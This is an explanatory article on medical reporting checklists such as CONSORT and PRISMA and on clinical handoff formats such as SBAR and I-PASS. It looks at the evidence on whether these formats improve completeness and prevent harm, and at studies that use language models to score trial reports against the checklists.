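# Reporting checklists and structured handoff formats: do fixed content requirements prevent harmful omissions, and can AI outputs be checked against them?

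## What does it mean to fix in advance what a text must contain?

Reporting checklists and structured handoff formats are lists of required content that a profession sets before anyone writes the text. Medical journals ask authors to follow reporting guidelines, which are published lists of what a research report must state. Hospitals use set formats for handoffs, in which one clinician transfers information about a patient, and responsibility for that patient, to another. Both are meant to stop people from leaving out information that the next person needs.

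CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is a checklist for reports of randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. It dates from 1996, and *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is the current version. PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic reviews and Meta-Analyses) is the equivalent for systematic reviews, which collect and assess the studies on a question. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) sets out its current 27 items. SBAR arranges a clinical message in the order situation, background, assessment, recommendation. I-PASS is a handoff format with five parts, one for each letter: illness severity (how ill the patient is), a patient summary, a list of actions still to take, situation awareness and contingency plans (what might go wrong and what to do about it), and a synthesis, in which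 the person taking over sums up what they have heard. Many others exist. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), selected twelve handoff tools for study.

Professionals need such lists because they can leave out important information. The EQUATOR Network's *What are reporting guidelines?* (2025), a guide from an organisation that promotes reporting guidelines, attributes gaps in research papers to oversight and to authors not considering what their readers need. Handoffs can have similar gaps. The Joint Commission's *Inadequate hand-off communication* (2017), an alert from the body that accredits US hospitals, describes a scenario in which a soldier with a brain injury and two amputations arrives at a rehabilitation unit without his family. He is confused and keeps trying to get out of bed, and the admitting nurse does not know why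 he has a pain-relief pump or a urinary catheter.

### Items, elements and open slots

It is hard to tell whether a text is missing anything, because the reader sees only what the writer included and would have to think of everything else that might have belonged there. A template limits the check to a known set of items. Here, "template" means any list of required content fixed before the text is written, whether a checklist or a set of headings. The checker can look in a note for the patient's allergies, then the medicines, and so on through the list.

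A fixed list also limits checking to the items it names. People who write these lists acknowledge this. The EQUATOR Network's *What is a reporting guideline?* (2025) describes a guideline as a minimum list of information, and Hopewell and colleagues likewise present their items as minimum content and leave authors free to add whatever else they think important. Yet the EQUATOR guide also recommends attaching a completed checklist so that authors can "reassure editors and peer reviewers their article is complete". A completed checklist supports only the narrower claim that the article contains the listed items.

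Each line of a checklist is an item, and the details needed to satisfy it are its elements. The CONSORT item on outcomes requires four elements for each outcome: the thing measured (such as systolic blood pressure), the form used in the analysis (such as change from baseline), how the researchers combine it across patients (such as a median) and the time point. A report containing only "we measured blood pressure" addresses the item but meets just one of its elements.

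Some items are conditional. CONSORT requires authors to explain why a trial ended or stopped only "if relevant", and to describe how blinding worked only if there was blinding. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* (Page, Moher and colleagues, 2021) marks such elements with the word "If" and counts them only where they apply. The checker therefore has to decide first whether the condition holds, and the text may not show it. If a trial report does not mention early stopping, the trial may have run to its planned end, or the authors may have left the stopping out. The PRISMA guidance mostly asks authors to report what they did, and lets them judge whether to mention what they did not do. On a ward the same ambiguity can be dangerous. A blank allergy line might mean that the patient has no allergies or that nobody asked, while "no known drug allergies" at least shows that somebody considered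 the question.

Items also differ in how specific they are. The Joint Commission's ten-item list of critical handoff content includes the patient's code status, which tells staff whether to attempt resuscitation if the heart stops. It also includes a "patient summary" covering the events before admission, the hospital course, the ongoing assessment and the plan of care. Code status can serve as a closed item, a requirement narrow enough for a checker to answer yes or no. The patient summary is an open slot, a heading that can hold anything relevant. Either "Pneumonia, improving" or a careful page would fill it, so checking that it is filled shows little about whether the summary is adequate. Open slots do leave room for unusual facts that no committee foresaw. SBAR and I-PASS consist largely of open slots, while CONSORT's items range from closed, such as a trial's registration number, to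 open, such as its "scientific background and rationale".

Closed items are the natural ones to try checking automatically. A language model is an AI system that reads and writes text, such as those behind chatbots. An AI judge is a language model used to assess a text, often one that another model wrote. A template gives an AI judge a definite set of questions, as it does for a journal editor or a senior nurse.

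### Two fractions

A checker who has gone through the list can turn the answers into a score. Template coverage is the share of a template's applicable items that a text satisfies:

template coverage = applicable items satisfied ÷ applicable items

A checklist score depends on what counts as satisfying an item. In *Poor reporting of multivariable prediction model studies*, Heus, Damen and colleagues (2018) used the TRIPOD reporting guideline to score reports of 170 models that predict a person's risk of having or developing a disease. They split the guideline's items into elements and gave credit for an item only if every element was present. The item on model performance required both discrimination (how well the model separates people who have the outcome from people who do not) and calibration (whether the predicted risks match what happens). Reports gave discrimination for 79% of the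 models and calibration for 29%, but only 14% satisfied the item. Averaging the two elements would have given a more lenient score of 54%.

Heus and colleagues excluded inapplicable conditional items from both the numerator and the denominator of the score, so a study was not marked down for omitting what it had no reason to report. Where only one element of an item was irrelevant, such as follow-up dates in a study of diagnosis, they counted that element as reported. A report that only developed a model was scored on 31 items, and one that developed a model and then tested it on other patients was scored on 37, so two papers with the same percentage may have been scored against different lists.

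Template coverage takes the list as given. Source coverage starts from the underlying record instead, and is the share of the important facts in that record that a text contains:

source coverage = important facts stated ÷ important facts in the record

An invented patient shows how far the two can differ. Mrs Dunn, who is 78, is in hospital with pneumonia. At 8 pm the day doctor hands her over to the night doctor with a written note. Her record holds twelve facts that matter for the night, and the ward's template has eight closed items, each capturing one of those facts. Everything the note states is correct.

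| Fact in Mrs Dunn's record | Ward's item | In the note? |
|---|---|---|
| She came in with pneumonia in the right lung | Reason for admission | Yes |
| Penicillin makes her throat swell | Drug allergies | Yes |
| She does not want resuscitation if her heart stops | Code status | Yes |
| Ten units of insulin are due at 22:00 | Medicines due overnight | Yes |
| Her oxygen level was 92% at 19:00, on two litres of oxygen a minute | Latest vital signs, with time | Yes |
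| Her potassium was slightly low this morning | Latest blood results, with date | Yes |
| The result of a test for bacteria in her blood is due tonight | Results still awaited | No |
| Her daughter's mobile number | Family contact | Yes |
| She was confused last night and tried to climb out of bed | None | Yes |
| The day team stopped her blood-pressure tablets after her pressure fell, and nobody should restart them overnight | None | No |
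| A senior doctor also suspects a clot in the lung and wants a scan if she needs more oxygen | None | No |
| She is deaf in one ear and nods at questions she has not heard | None | No |

The note satisfies seven of the eight items, so its template coverage is 87.5%. It also mentions the confusion, which no item required, so it states eight of the twelve facts and its source coverage is 66.7%. Checking the note against the ward's list reveals only one of the four missing facts, the awaited blood test.

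Mrs Dunn is fictional, but facts like these do get lost or go unrequested. In *Patient handoffs and multi-specialty trainee perspectives across an institution*, one trainee doctor described a handoff without a code status, which caused confusion when the patient became unstable overnight. Others wanted a list of "Things NOT to change overnight" and family phone numbers, because the contact in the hospital's system was often not the best one. According to *When teamwork is not enough*, a study of hospital teams, failing to communicate pending test results or changes in a patient's condition clearly can delay treatment and lead to preventable harm.

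Anyone with the note and the ward's list can work out the note's template coverage, at least roughly. Checking source coverage also requires the whole record and a judgement about which of its facts are important. The count of twelve for Mrs Dunn is stipulated, but two doctors reading a real record might well count differently, and what matters on one ward may not matter on another. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, which examined handoffs in one hospital's general medicine division, calls for work to adapt the key elements under each I-PASS letter to the context.

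Both fractions count every omission equally. Omitting the suspected clot lowers the note's score by one twelfth, the same as omitting the deaf ear, though a doctor would hardly treat the two as equal. A single percentage also doesn't show where the gaps are, which is why *Citation and adherence to TRIPOD guidelines by published radiological prognostic models* broke its scores down by section of the guideline.

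### From a filled-in item to an averted harm

People adopt templates because omissions can hurt someone. For a required item to prevent harm, four things have to happen in turn:

1. The item is present in the text.
2. It is adequate, meaning correct, current and specific enough to act on.
3. The reader uses it.
4. The reader's action averts a harm that would otherwise have occurred.

The handoff note can fail to protect Mrs Dunn, who is allergic to penicillin, at any of these points. It might omit the allergy. It might say "allergies: yes", which fills the line but doesn't tell the night doctor which drug to avoid. The note might be complete, but the doctor might prescribe before reading it. Or the doctor might read it and correctly choose another antibiotic when the pharmacy's software would have blocked the penicillin anyway, so the note prevented no harm.

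In practice, a required item can easily be present but inadequate. *Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition*, a review of handovers from emergency departments, warns that the effect of SBAR depends partly on whether staff use it to convey uncertainty that the receiver can act on or "merely complete a form". Even an adequate item may go unused, because what is clear to the sender may mean little to the receiver. In *Potential uses of AI for perioperative nursing handoffs*, nurses who care for patients after surgery often described handoffs full of details that they found irrelevant or could not understand.

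Studies rarely follow the whole chain from a handoff format to patient harm. AHRQ says researchers postulate that these formats prevent harm by improving communication about the important parts of a patient's care. It also notes that the field has no single safety measure for judging handoffs, partly because a bad handoff usually contributes to a run of failures and seldom causes an injury alone, so its own effect is hard to isolate. Of three handoff studies in the agency's previous report, two measured what staff knew or felt, including their satisfaction, and did not measure patient safety.

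AHRQ discusses a 2021 systematic review of 28 controlled studies of SBAR, ten of which recorded clinical outcomes such as deaths or unplanned admissions to intensive care. None of those ten also checked whether messages became clearer or whether staff followed the format. Readers therefore can't tell whether clearer messages caused any improvement in patient outcomes, or whether a lack of improvement meant that the format failed or that staff didn't use it.

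*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), a study of I-PASS in nine hospitals, measured more of the chain from required content to patient harm than most studies do. The researchers checked whether handoffs contained nine written and five spoken elements, and separately counted preventable adverse events, which are harms to patients caused by errors in care. But the hospitals introduced the format together with training, observation by senior staff and a publicity campaign, so a fall in harm would not show how much the required content had contributed.

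Journal checklists affect patients even less directly. Hopewell and colleagues warn that CONSORT is not a tool for judging a trial's quality. A report can satisfy an item by clearly describing a poor method, and patients benefit from that description only if a later reader notices the flaw and trusts the result less. The EQUATOR Network tells authors that "transparent research leads to better patient outcomes". That may be true, but a count of completed items is evidence only of transparent reporting.

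## What do CONSORT and PRISMA require, and did reports become more complete?

Most doctors know a trial only through its published report. If the report does not explain how the researchers ran the trial, readers cannot tell whether the result is reliable. Such gaps were once common. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites older surveys in which the mechanism for allocating treatments was missing from 89% of trial reports on rheumatoid arthritis, 48% of those in obstetrics and gynaecology journals and 44% of those in general medical journals.

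Two initiatives proposed reporting standards in 1994, and their work led to CONSORT in 1996. Douglas Altman, a statistician who helped develop it, wrote that year that "readers should not have to infer what was probably done". The CONSORT group revised the checklist in 2001, 2010 and 2025. Since 2001, each version has come with a long companion article that explains every item and quotes good examples from published trials.

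For the 2025 version of CONSORT, Hopewell and colleagues searched the literature for suggested changes to the 2010 list and built a database of research on reporting and bias in trials. They also took suggestions from the developers of related guidelines. They then put the candidate changes to a Delphi survey, in which a panel rates proposals over several rounds. The first round had 317 participants and the third had 290. Thirty invited experts discussed the results over two days in March 2023. The organisers held anonymous polls where opinions differed, but set no minimum level of support for an item. A smaller executive group settled the wording and sent the draft back to the experts for comment.

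Evidence can show that reports often omit a detail, or that trials that don't report it tend to give inflated results. How much detail to require is a matter of judgement, so the checklist also reflects the views of the people consulted. The survey's participants included 198 statisticians, methodologists or epidemiologists and 17 patient representatives.

### The 30 items and the flow diagram

The CONSORT 2025 checklist has 30 numbered items, or 42 if lettered parts are counted separately. Nearly half of the 30 items concern methods.

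| Part of the report | Items | What authors must state |
|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 1 | That this is a randomised trial, with a structured summary |
| Open science | 2–5 | Where to find the registration, protocol, analysis plan and data; who paid; the authors' conflicts of interest |
| Introduction | 6–7 | Why the trial was needed and what it aimed to find out about benefits and harms |
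| Methods | 8–21 | Who could take part, what each group was meant to receive, the outcomes, how researchers looked for harms, the sample size, randomisation, blinding and statistics |
| Results | 22–28 | How many people reached each stage, the dates, the treatment as delivered, the groups' starting characteristics, and the results for every outcome and harm |
| Discussion | 29–30 | What the results mean and what limits them |

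Several items are included because a result can look convincing until the reader learns how the researchers got it. Item 16b, for example, requires authors to explain any interim analyses, which are analyses of the results before the trial is over. If researchers test for an effect five times at the usual 5% threshold without adjustment, the chance of a false positive rises to about 19%. Hopewell and colleagues also describe a review of 143 trials that stopped early because the treatment seemed to work. Half had stopped after 66 or fewer outcome events, and the median reduction in risk was 53%. The trials with the fewest events showed the largest effects. Readers who know that a trial stopped early can treat a dramatic result with more caution.

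CONSORT also calls for a flow diagram showing how many people the researchers assessed, assigned to each group, treated, followed up and analysed, with the reasons for any losses. The format is flexible, but the counts matter because people who drop out of a trial often differ from those who stay. They may have become sicker, or the treatment may have harmed them.

Suppose researchers assign 100 people with back pain to a new drug and 100 to a placebo. Twenty people in the drug group stop because of nausea, and the researchers leave them out of the analysis. Of the remaining 80, 48 improve, which is 60%. In the placebo group, 50 of 100 improve, so the drug seems to have a ten-point advantage. But if only four of the 20 who stopped had improved, the total would be 52 of the 100 people assigned to the drug, and the advantage would shrink to two points. A flow diagram would show that 100 people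 were assigned to the drug, 20 were lost to nausea and 80 were analysed, which readers couldn't learn from the percentages alone.

Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of general medical journals in which articles with a flow diagram gave a much fuller account of what happened to participants. Drawing the diagram may have led authors to find and report the numbers, or careful authors may be more likely to include one.

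### Allocation concealment

Randomisation makes the groups in a trial comparable at the start, apart from chance differences. It requires an unpredictable sequence of assignments and allocation concealment, which means that the person enrolling patients does not know which treatment comes next.

A doctor who believes in a new drug might learn that the next patient will receive it. If a very frail patient then arrives, the doctor may judge her unsuitable for the trial or ask her to come back next week. Even if the sequence is perfectly random, many such decisions leave the drug group with healthier patients, whose better results make the drug look more effective than it is.

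Concealment can fail in many ways. Staff can hold a thin envelope up to the light, or open envelopes out of order until they find the assignment they want. They can also guess some sequences. Researchers often randomise in blocks to keep the groups equal in size, and in a block of four with two places for each treatment, anyone who knows the first three assignments also knows the fourth. Guessing is easiest in an unblinded trial, where staff see each treatment after assignment. Hopewell and colleagues cite a study of 179 unblinded trials that linked small blocks to subversion of the sequence.

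Common safeguards include a central computer or telephone service and sequentially numbered, opaque, sealed envelopes. One trial team quoted in the CONSORT guidance lined its envelopes with aluminium foil, wrote the patient's details on the outside, and then filmed the envelopes while they were still sealed. A second researcher later checked the recordings.

Concealment is easy to confuse with blinding, which keeps people from knowing the treatment after assignment. Concealment is always possible because it only has to last until assignment, whereas blinding is sometimes impossible, as when one group has surgery and the other has physiotherapy.

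Trials with inadequate or unclear concealment have, on average, produced larger estimates of treatment effects than trials that reported adequate concealment. A sentence such as "we randomly allocated patients to two groups" is not enough, because it could describe a well-protected trial or one in which doctors chose which treatment each patient got. Researchers who inspected trial protocols found that some trials had concealed their allocation properly without mentioning it in the report. When a report doesn't mention concealment, readers therefore risk either discarding good evidence or accepting biased results.

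### Harms

Reports of harms can mislead even when every number in them is correct. Suppose two drug trials each report headaches in 5% of patients, but staff in the first asked every patient about headaches at every visit, while staff in the second recorded only the headaches patients mentioned. The second drug may well cause more headaches than the first.

CONSORT 2025 therefore has one item for how researchers defined and assessed harms, and another for all the harms in each group. The guidance covers who assessed the harms, whether they knew which treatment the patient had received, when they asked about harms and for how long. If the researchers grouped events under a heading such as "serious", they should define it.

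Trial reports often omit this information. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 184 drug trials published in four leading medical journals in 2015 and 2016. Of the trial reports, 28% gave no details of how researchers had collected data on harms, and 89% did not identify who had decided whether the drug was responsible. If a report counts only harms "related to treatment", that person's decisions determine which harms the reader sees.

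A single trial is usually too small or too short to measure uncommon harms well. Researchers can get a better estimate by combining several trials, but only if each report gives usable data. An omission from one report can therefore weaken later reviews that rely on that report.

### What changed in 2025

Hopewell and colleagues list seven additions to the 2010 checklist:

- how others can obtain the trial's data and statistical code
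- the authors' conflicts of interest
- how patients or the public helped to design, run or report the trial
- eligibility criteria for the hospitals and staff delivering the treatments
- how researchers assessed harms
- which participants each analysis includes, and what researchers did about missing data
- how staff actually delivered the treatments, and what other care patients received

Some of these requirements fill gaps that earlier research had found. In a review of 102 trials of weight-loss surgery, only 14% of reports described how surgeons had actually performed the operation. In a review of 192 drug trials for chronic diseases, only a third of reports covered whether patients had taken their medicine. If most patients in a trial did not take the drug, a finding of "no effect" is weak evidence that the drug does not work.

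The group also rewrote three items. Authors must now give access to the statistical analysis plan as well as the protocol, report any important unplanned outcomes or analyses, and state how many people had data for each outcome. The group deleted one item, on how far the findings apply to other patients and settings, and moved that subject into the item on limitations. An expanded checklist breaks each item into its elements.

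CONSORT is still a minimum standard for what to report, and it does not prescribe an article's order or structure. The CONSORT group encourages authors to acknowledge anything they did not do or had to change, which would make it clearer whether a missing item was not done or just not reported.

A longer list also has drawbacks. CONSORT already has separate extensions for particular kinds of trial, such as those that randomise whole clinics or villages. In the editorial *Improving the completeness and transparency of protocols and reports of randomized trials*, Moher, Boutron and colleagues, who lead the CONSORT group, count 262 reporting guidelines and extensions across health research. They believe the number of extensions for trials probably confuses and burdens authors, and they plan to reduce it.

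### PRISMA: a clear report of a review is not the same as a good review

Systematic reviews had similar problems. Cynthia Mulrow appraised 50 medical review articles from 1985 and 1986, and only one clearly specified how its authors had found, selected and appraised the studies (Page and Moher, 2017, *Evaluations of the uptake and impact of the Preferred Reporting Items*). In 1999, an international group published QUOROM, a guideline for reviews that pool the results of randomised trials. Its successor, PRISMA, appeared in 2009, and the current version, PRISMA 2020, in 2021.

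PRISMA 2020 has 27 items, or 42 if sub-items are counted separately. Among other things, authors must give their full search strategy, explain how they judged the risk of bias in each study, assess how certain the evidence is, and state whether they registered a protocol and whether they later departed from it. Page and colleagues designed the list mainly for reviews of health interventions, but many items also apply to other kinds of review.

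PRISMA's items, like CONSORT's, cover what authors report, not how well they conduct the review. The item on sources requires a team to list the databases it searched, so a team that searched only one small database can satisfy it by naming that database, even if the search missed half of the relevant studies.

Many review authors appear to misunderstand what PRISMA is for. Østengaard, Korfitsen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISMA 2020 Is a Reporting Guideline for Systematic Reviews*, examined 200 randomly chosen reviews that cited PRISMA 2020. In 55.5%, the authors described using it for something other than reporting, typically to guide how they carried out the review. Only 20.5% clearly described it as a guide to reporting, and 24% were ambiguous. Some of this may be loose wording, since Østengaard and colleagues judged only the sentences in which authors described their use of PRISMA. But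 the checklist would not give an author who did use it to plan a review enough guidance. For example, it tells authors to report their risk-of-bias method but doesn't advise them on choosing one.

### Do journals that endorse CONSORT publish fuller reports?

The largest comparison of journals that endorse CONSORT with journals that don't is a Cochrane systematic review by Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), *CONsolidated Standards Of Reporting Trials (CONSORT) and the completeness of reporting*. It found 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials, though half of the evaluations included 123 trials or fewer. A journal counted as endorsing CONSORT if it required or recommended the checklist in its instructions, supported it in an editorial, or required authors to submit a completed copy.

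*Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (2012), the reviewers' summary for the journal *Systematic Reviews*, compares 27 outcomes: the 22 items of the 2001 checklist, four details of blinding and a total score. Journals that endorsed CONSORT did better on 25 of them, but only five differences were statistically significant, meaning too large to be easily explained by chance.

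| Outcome | Endorsing compared with non-endorsing journals | 99% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation concealment | 1.81 times as likely to be adequate | 1.25 to 2.61 |
| Sample size | 1.61 times | 1.13 to 2.29 |
| Generation of the random sequence | 1.59 times | 1.38 to 1.84 |
| Scientific background | 1.07 times | 1.01 to 1.14 |
| Total score | 0.68 standard deviations higher | 0.38 to 0.98 |

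In endorsing journals, 393 of 876 trial reports (45%) adequately described allocation concealment, one of the details that matter most for bias, compared with 329 of 1,520 (22%) in other journals. The difference for scientific background was small, probably because nearly all authors explain why they did a trial, with or without a checklist.

The 25 favourable outcomes are weaker evidence than 25 independent results would be, because many came from the same trials in the same journals and the total score is calculated from the individual items. When Hopewell and colleagues presented the 2025 checklist, they cited the 25 of 27 favourable outcomes without adding that only five of the differences were significant. They did acknowledge that such evidence cannot prove cause and effect, and they raised the possibility that authors had learned to tick more items without giving readers more useful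 information.

None of the 50 evaluations was an experiment. Journals chose whether to endorse CONSORT, and authors chose where to send their work, so endorsing and non-endorsing journals may have differed in many other ways. Endorsing journals might also have employed statistical editors, allowed longer articles or attracted better-funded trials, and their editors might have adopted CONSORT because they already cared about reporting. Any of these confounders could produce fuller reports, but fewer than 8% of the evaluations reported adjusting for them.

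Confounding could in principle account for the whole gap in the reporting of concealment. Suppose CONSORT has no effect, but teams with a statistician describe concealment adequately in 60% of their reports and other teams in only 15%. If teams with a statistician write two-thirds of the reports in endorsing journals and one-sixth of those elsewhere, concealment will be described adequately in 45% of reports in endorsing journals and 22.5% of the others. The proportions in this example are invented, but the results match the observed figures almost exactly.

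The comparison might also understate what CONSORT can do. A journal that only recommended the checklist counted as endorsing it, even if nobody checked manuscripts against it. Authors could also follow CONSORT when writing for a journal that had not endorsed it. Both would narrow the gap between the groups. The Cochrane review shows that endorsement is associated with more complete reporting, especially of randomisation, but it does not establish how much CONSORT itself contributed.

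### A language model reads 21,041 trial reports

In older studies of reporting, people read a few dozen or a few hundred articles. Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to score 21,041 open-access articles from 1966 to 2024 against the 2010 checklist. They gave the model a whole article and one checklist item at a time, and it returned "met" or "not met" with its reasoning and a level of confidence.

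The researchers first tried the method on 50 articles that people had annotated sentence by sentence. The annotations confirmed 97% of the items that the model marked as met, but the model identified only 77% of the items annotated as met. It therefore missed items more often than it wrongly marked them as met. The researchers then restricted the analysis to decisions that the model had labelled as high-confidence, about nine in ten of the total. On the annotated articles, 92% of these decisions were correct.

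Four reviewers, three data scientists and one clinician, also checked the model's decisions on 70 articles from the main collection. They rated 81.2% of 2,210 decisions as correct, 10.4% as partly correct and 8.4% as wrong. The paper's figure of 91.7% agreement with experts counts the partly correct decisions as agreement. Because the reviewers were judging the model's answers rather than scoring the articles themselves, they may have been more inclined to agree.

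Conditional items were the hardest for the model to assess. If an article did not mention a change to the trial's methods, the model tended to mark the item as unreported, even though there may have been none to report. Srinivasan and colleagues dropped four such items from the analysis: changes to methods, changes to outcomes, interim analyses and the reasons for ending a trial. They acknowledge that this probably makes the model's overall performance look somewhat better than it was.

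Average template coverage rose from 27.3% for articles published between 1966 and 1990 to 33.9% for the 1990s and 57.0% for 2010 to 2024. An earlier version of the study, *Evaluating the Reporting Quality of 21,041 Randomized Controlled Trial Articles*, reported 56.1% for the latest period. Coverage varied between specialties, from 35.2% in pharmacology to 63.4% in urology and nephrology. The specialty figures cover all years, so a specialty with more old articles in the collection would tend to score lower.

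Completeness varied widely between items. Across the whole period, 95.9% of articles gave the scientific background and 89.2% the objectives. Only 16.1% described the mechanism for allocating treatments, 7.5% the randomisation procedures and 2.2% where to find the protocol. Just 1.6% discussed how far the results apply elsewhere, the lowest figure for any item.

Some of these low figures need careful interpretation. Few people in 1975 would have expected a trial report to say where to find a public protocol. The model also processed only the main article, while authors increasingly put detailed methods in a separate paper or a trial registry. Other studies cited by Hopewell and colleagues found that roughly 32% to 40% of trials adequately described how researchers generated the random sequence, far above 7.5%, although the model may have applied a narrower requirement. The results for the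 allocation mechanism have closer support from a separate evaluation of more than 176,000 trials, which found that reporting of allocation concealment rose from 5.1% in 1966–1990 to 19.3% in 2010–2018.

The overall level also depends on the scorer. In *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* (Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston, 2026), three language models scored the same 20 trials and gave averages of 80.8%, 64.4% and 54.7%. The rise over time is less affected because one model scored every period, but it would still be misleading if that model read old scanned pages less accurately.

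### Why the rise does not show that CONSORT worked

Trial reports have almost certainly become more complete since the 1960s, but much else about trials changed in the decades around CONSORT's introduction. Researchers began to register trials publicly, ethics committees and regulators asked for more documentation, and online publishing gave authors room for details that once had to be cut. Each of these changes could have made reports more complete without any checklist.

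The scoring favours recent articles because Srinivasan and colleagues applied the 2010 checklist to every article, including those written before any such checklist existed. Some items reflect practices that spread only after those early articles were written. The collection also contains only open-access articles, and those from the 1970s may come from quite different journals and kinds of trial than those from the 2010s.

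Srinivasan and colleagues note that much of the gain coincided with the CONSORT updates, but their periods are too broad to show whether the gain came after the updates. The 1990s figure, for example, combines the six years before CONSORT was first published in 1996 with the years just after. Yearly figures might show whether coverage was already rising before 1996 and whether it rose faster afterwards. Even then, to attribute the gain to CONSORT, researchers would need a comparison group from the same decades without it, which is hard to find because journals everywhere have promoted the guideline. A randomised trial can create a comparison group by randomly choosing which manuscripts get extra checks.

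### The evidence on PRISMA

Research on PRISMA has the same weakness. Page and Moher found 100 studies of the guideline and its extensions, but all were observational, and none was a controlled study planned in advance to test whether PRISMA had its intended effect. They called this surprising and contrasted it with the testing required before a drug can be sold.

Fifty-seven of the studies measured how well a total of 6,487 reviews followed PRISMA. Page and Moher looked separately at 2,382 reviews published from 2010 onwards, after PRISMA appeared. For each of 12 items, more than 80% of these reviews met the requirement. Most of these items were simple, such as identifying the article as a systematic review in its title. Fewer than 67% did so for each of nine others, including the full search strategy and the assessment of bias. Only 21% stated whether a protocol or registration existed.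 Page and Moher could not properly compare reviews from before and after PRISMA, because most of the studies had mixed older and newer reviews.

Later studies also find improvements that are hard to attribute to the checklists. *Quality of systematic reviews and meta‐analyses in dermatology* found that reviews in that field reported 3.6 more PRISMA items on average in 2019 than in 2010, though reporting of funding did not improve. By 2019, seven of the ten journals studied required or recommended PRISMA. But the paper describes the link between these policies and better reporting as difficult to establish, because journals apply the policies so differently.

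*Enhancing Reporting Quality Using the Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Review*, a 2025 study of emergency medicine journals, made a more direct comparison between reviews that used PRISMA 2020 and reviews from the same period that did not. Of the 41 items compared, reviews that used PRISMA 2020 did significantly better on only one, bias from missing results. With 41 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, one or two significant differences would be expected by chance. However, the study's totals imply that only 31 reviews had used PRISMA 2020, against 100 that had not, so it could easily have missed moderate benefits.

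Reviews whose authors say they followed PRISMA can still fail to meet many of its requirements. In *Adherence to PRISMA 2020 statement assessed through the expanded checklist*, Ivaldi, Burgos and colleagues (2024) examined 67 reviews whose authors reported using PRISMA 2020. On average, the reviews satisfied 42.6% of the items, and the best satisfied 76.2%. Only eight gave an adequate search strategy, and only five adequately described how their authors would assess the certainty of the evidence.

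That average is low partly because the scoring was strict. Ivaldi and colleagues gave credit only if a review contained every essential element of an item, and they marked an inapplicable item as missing unless the authors had said it did not apply. *Reporting Quality of Meta-Analyses of Randomized Controlled Trials*, a 2025 study of reviews on preventing knee and ankle injuries in footballers, reports average adherence of 70.4%. The gap between 42.6% and 70.4% may be due as much to the scoring rules and the choice of reviews as to how well the authors wrote.

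The PRISMA comparisons have the same confounding problem as the CONSORT ones. *Association of Use of GRADE, Protocol Registration, and Journal Impact Factor*, a 2025 study of reviews in rehabilitation journals, scored each review for both reporting and methods. Reviews with a registered protocol had a median PRISMA 2020 score of 29, against 25 for the others. They also had a higher median score on AMSTAR 2, a tool for judging how well a review was conducted (11 against 8). Registration is itself a PRISMA item, which accounts for a little of the difference in reporting. The rest may arise because careful teams register their protocols, use better methods and write fuller reports. If those teams also favour journals that endorse PRISMA, reviews in those journals will be more completely reported even if the journals' policies have no effect.

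Those policies are often weak. Only eight of the 100 studies Page and Moher found examined journal endorsement, six of them at journals that merely recommended or encouraged PRISMA and two at journals that asked for a completed checklist. Page and Moher point out that authors may never read the recommendation, and that busy editors and reviewers may ignore a completed checklist. Moher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they could not tell whether staff at journals endorsing reporting guidelines read all of the completed checklists, a sample of them or none.

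## What happens when a journal checks the checklist?

A journal that wants fuller reports can ask authors to complete a checklist, give them a writing tool based on it, remind peer reviewers (outside experts who advise the editor) to look for certain items, or have a specialist compare each manuscript with the list. Researchers have tested all four in randomised trials, which avoid the confounding in the Cochrane comparison of journals. Assessors score the texts, usually without knowing which group each came from.

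### Asking authors for a completed form

The easiest policy is to require a completed checklist. Hair, Macleod and colleagues tested this at *PLOS ONE*, a large online journal, in a trial known as IICARus, reported in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (2019). They used ARRIVE, a reporting guideline for experiments on live animals. Between March and June 2015 they randomised 1,689 manuscripts. For half of them, the journal told authors that the paper could not go forward without a completed checklist giving the page on which each item appeared. If no checklist arrived, staff asked once more and then let the paper through, and nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts.

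Trained assessors scored the 672 papers that the journal accepted. They divided ARRIVE into 38 subitems, and no paper in either group satisfied them all. This was a strict test, since a paper with a 90% chance of meeting each of 38 independent requirements would meet all of them less than 2% of the time. But less strict measures also showed little improvement. The median paper satisfied 39.5% of the applicable subitems in the group asked for a form and 36.8% in the other group. The only subitem that improved significantly was details of how the animals lived, such as their food, water and hours of light, which 74.1% of papers satisfied in the group asked for a form, compared with 52.1% in the other group.

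The form may have had a small effect elsewhere. Of the 38 subitems, 29 were reported more often in the group asked for a form and six less often. Most of the differences were only a few percentage points, and the trial was too small to confirm gains of that size for individual subitems. The request had little effect on the details that readers most need to judge bias. Only three of the 332 papers in the form group covered all four of randomisation, blinding, sample size and excluded animals, compared with five of 340 in the other group.

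A completed checklist can also misdescribe the paper. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies*, a study of animal research in one country, found only three papers with a completed checklist, and the checklists did not always match the text. Three checklists are too few to show how common such mismatches are, but an editor who reads only the checklist would miss them.

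### Building the list into the writing

Authors have usually finished the paper by the time they fill in a checklist, and may not want to reopen it. Barnes, Boutron and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of an online writing aid tool*, tried giving people the requirements as they wrote. Their tool, COBWEB, displays a CONSORT item above an empty text box, with bullet points for each element and an example of good reporting. For a trial of surgery, the bullet points include the anaesthesia and the care before and after the operation.

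Forty-one master's and doctoral students each had four hours to write the methods section of a paper from the protocol of a real trial. The section had six parts, and each student had the tool for three of them, chosen at random. Parts written with the tool scored 7.1 out of 10 for completeness, compared with 5.0 for the others. The 95% confidence interval for the difference (roughly, the range of true differences that fit the data) was 1.5 to 2.7 points.

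The tool helped most with describing the trial's design, where the average score rose from 2.7 to 8.1, and randomisation, where it rose from 4.6 to 8.4. It made no clear difference for blinding or outcomes, on which the students scored above 6 without it. Text written with the tool scored 1.7 points higher for completeness than the published articles on the same trials, although the assessors knew which texts had been published.

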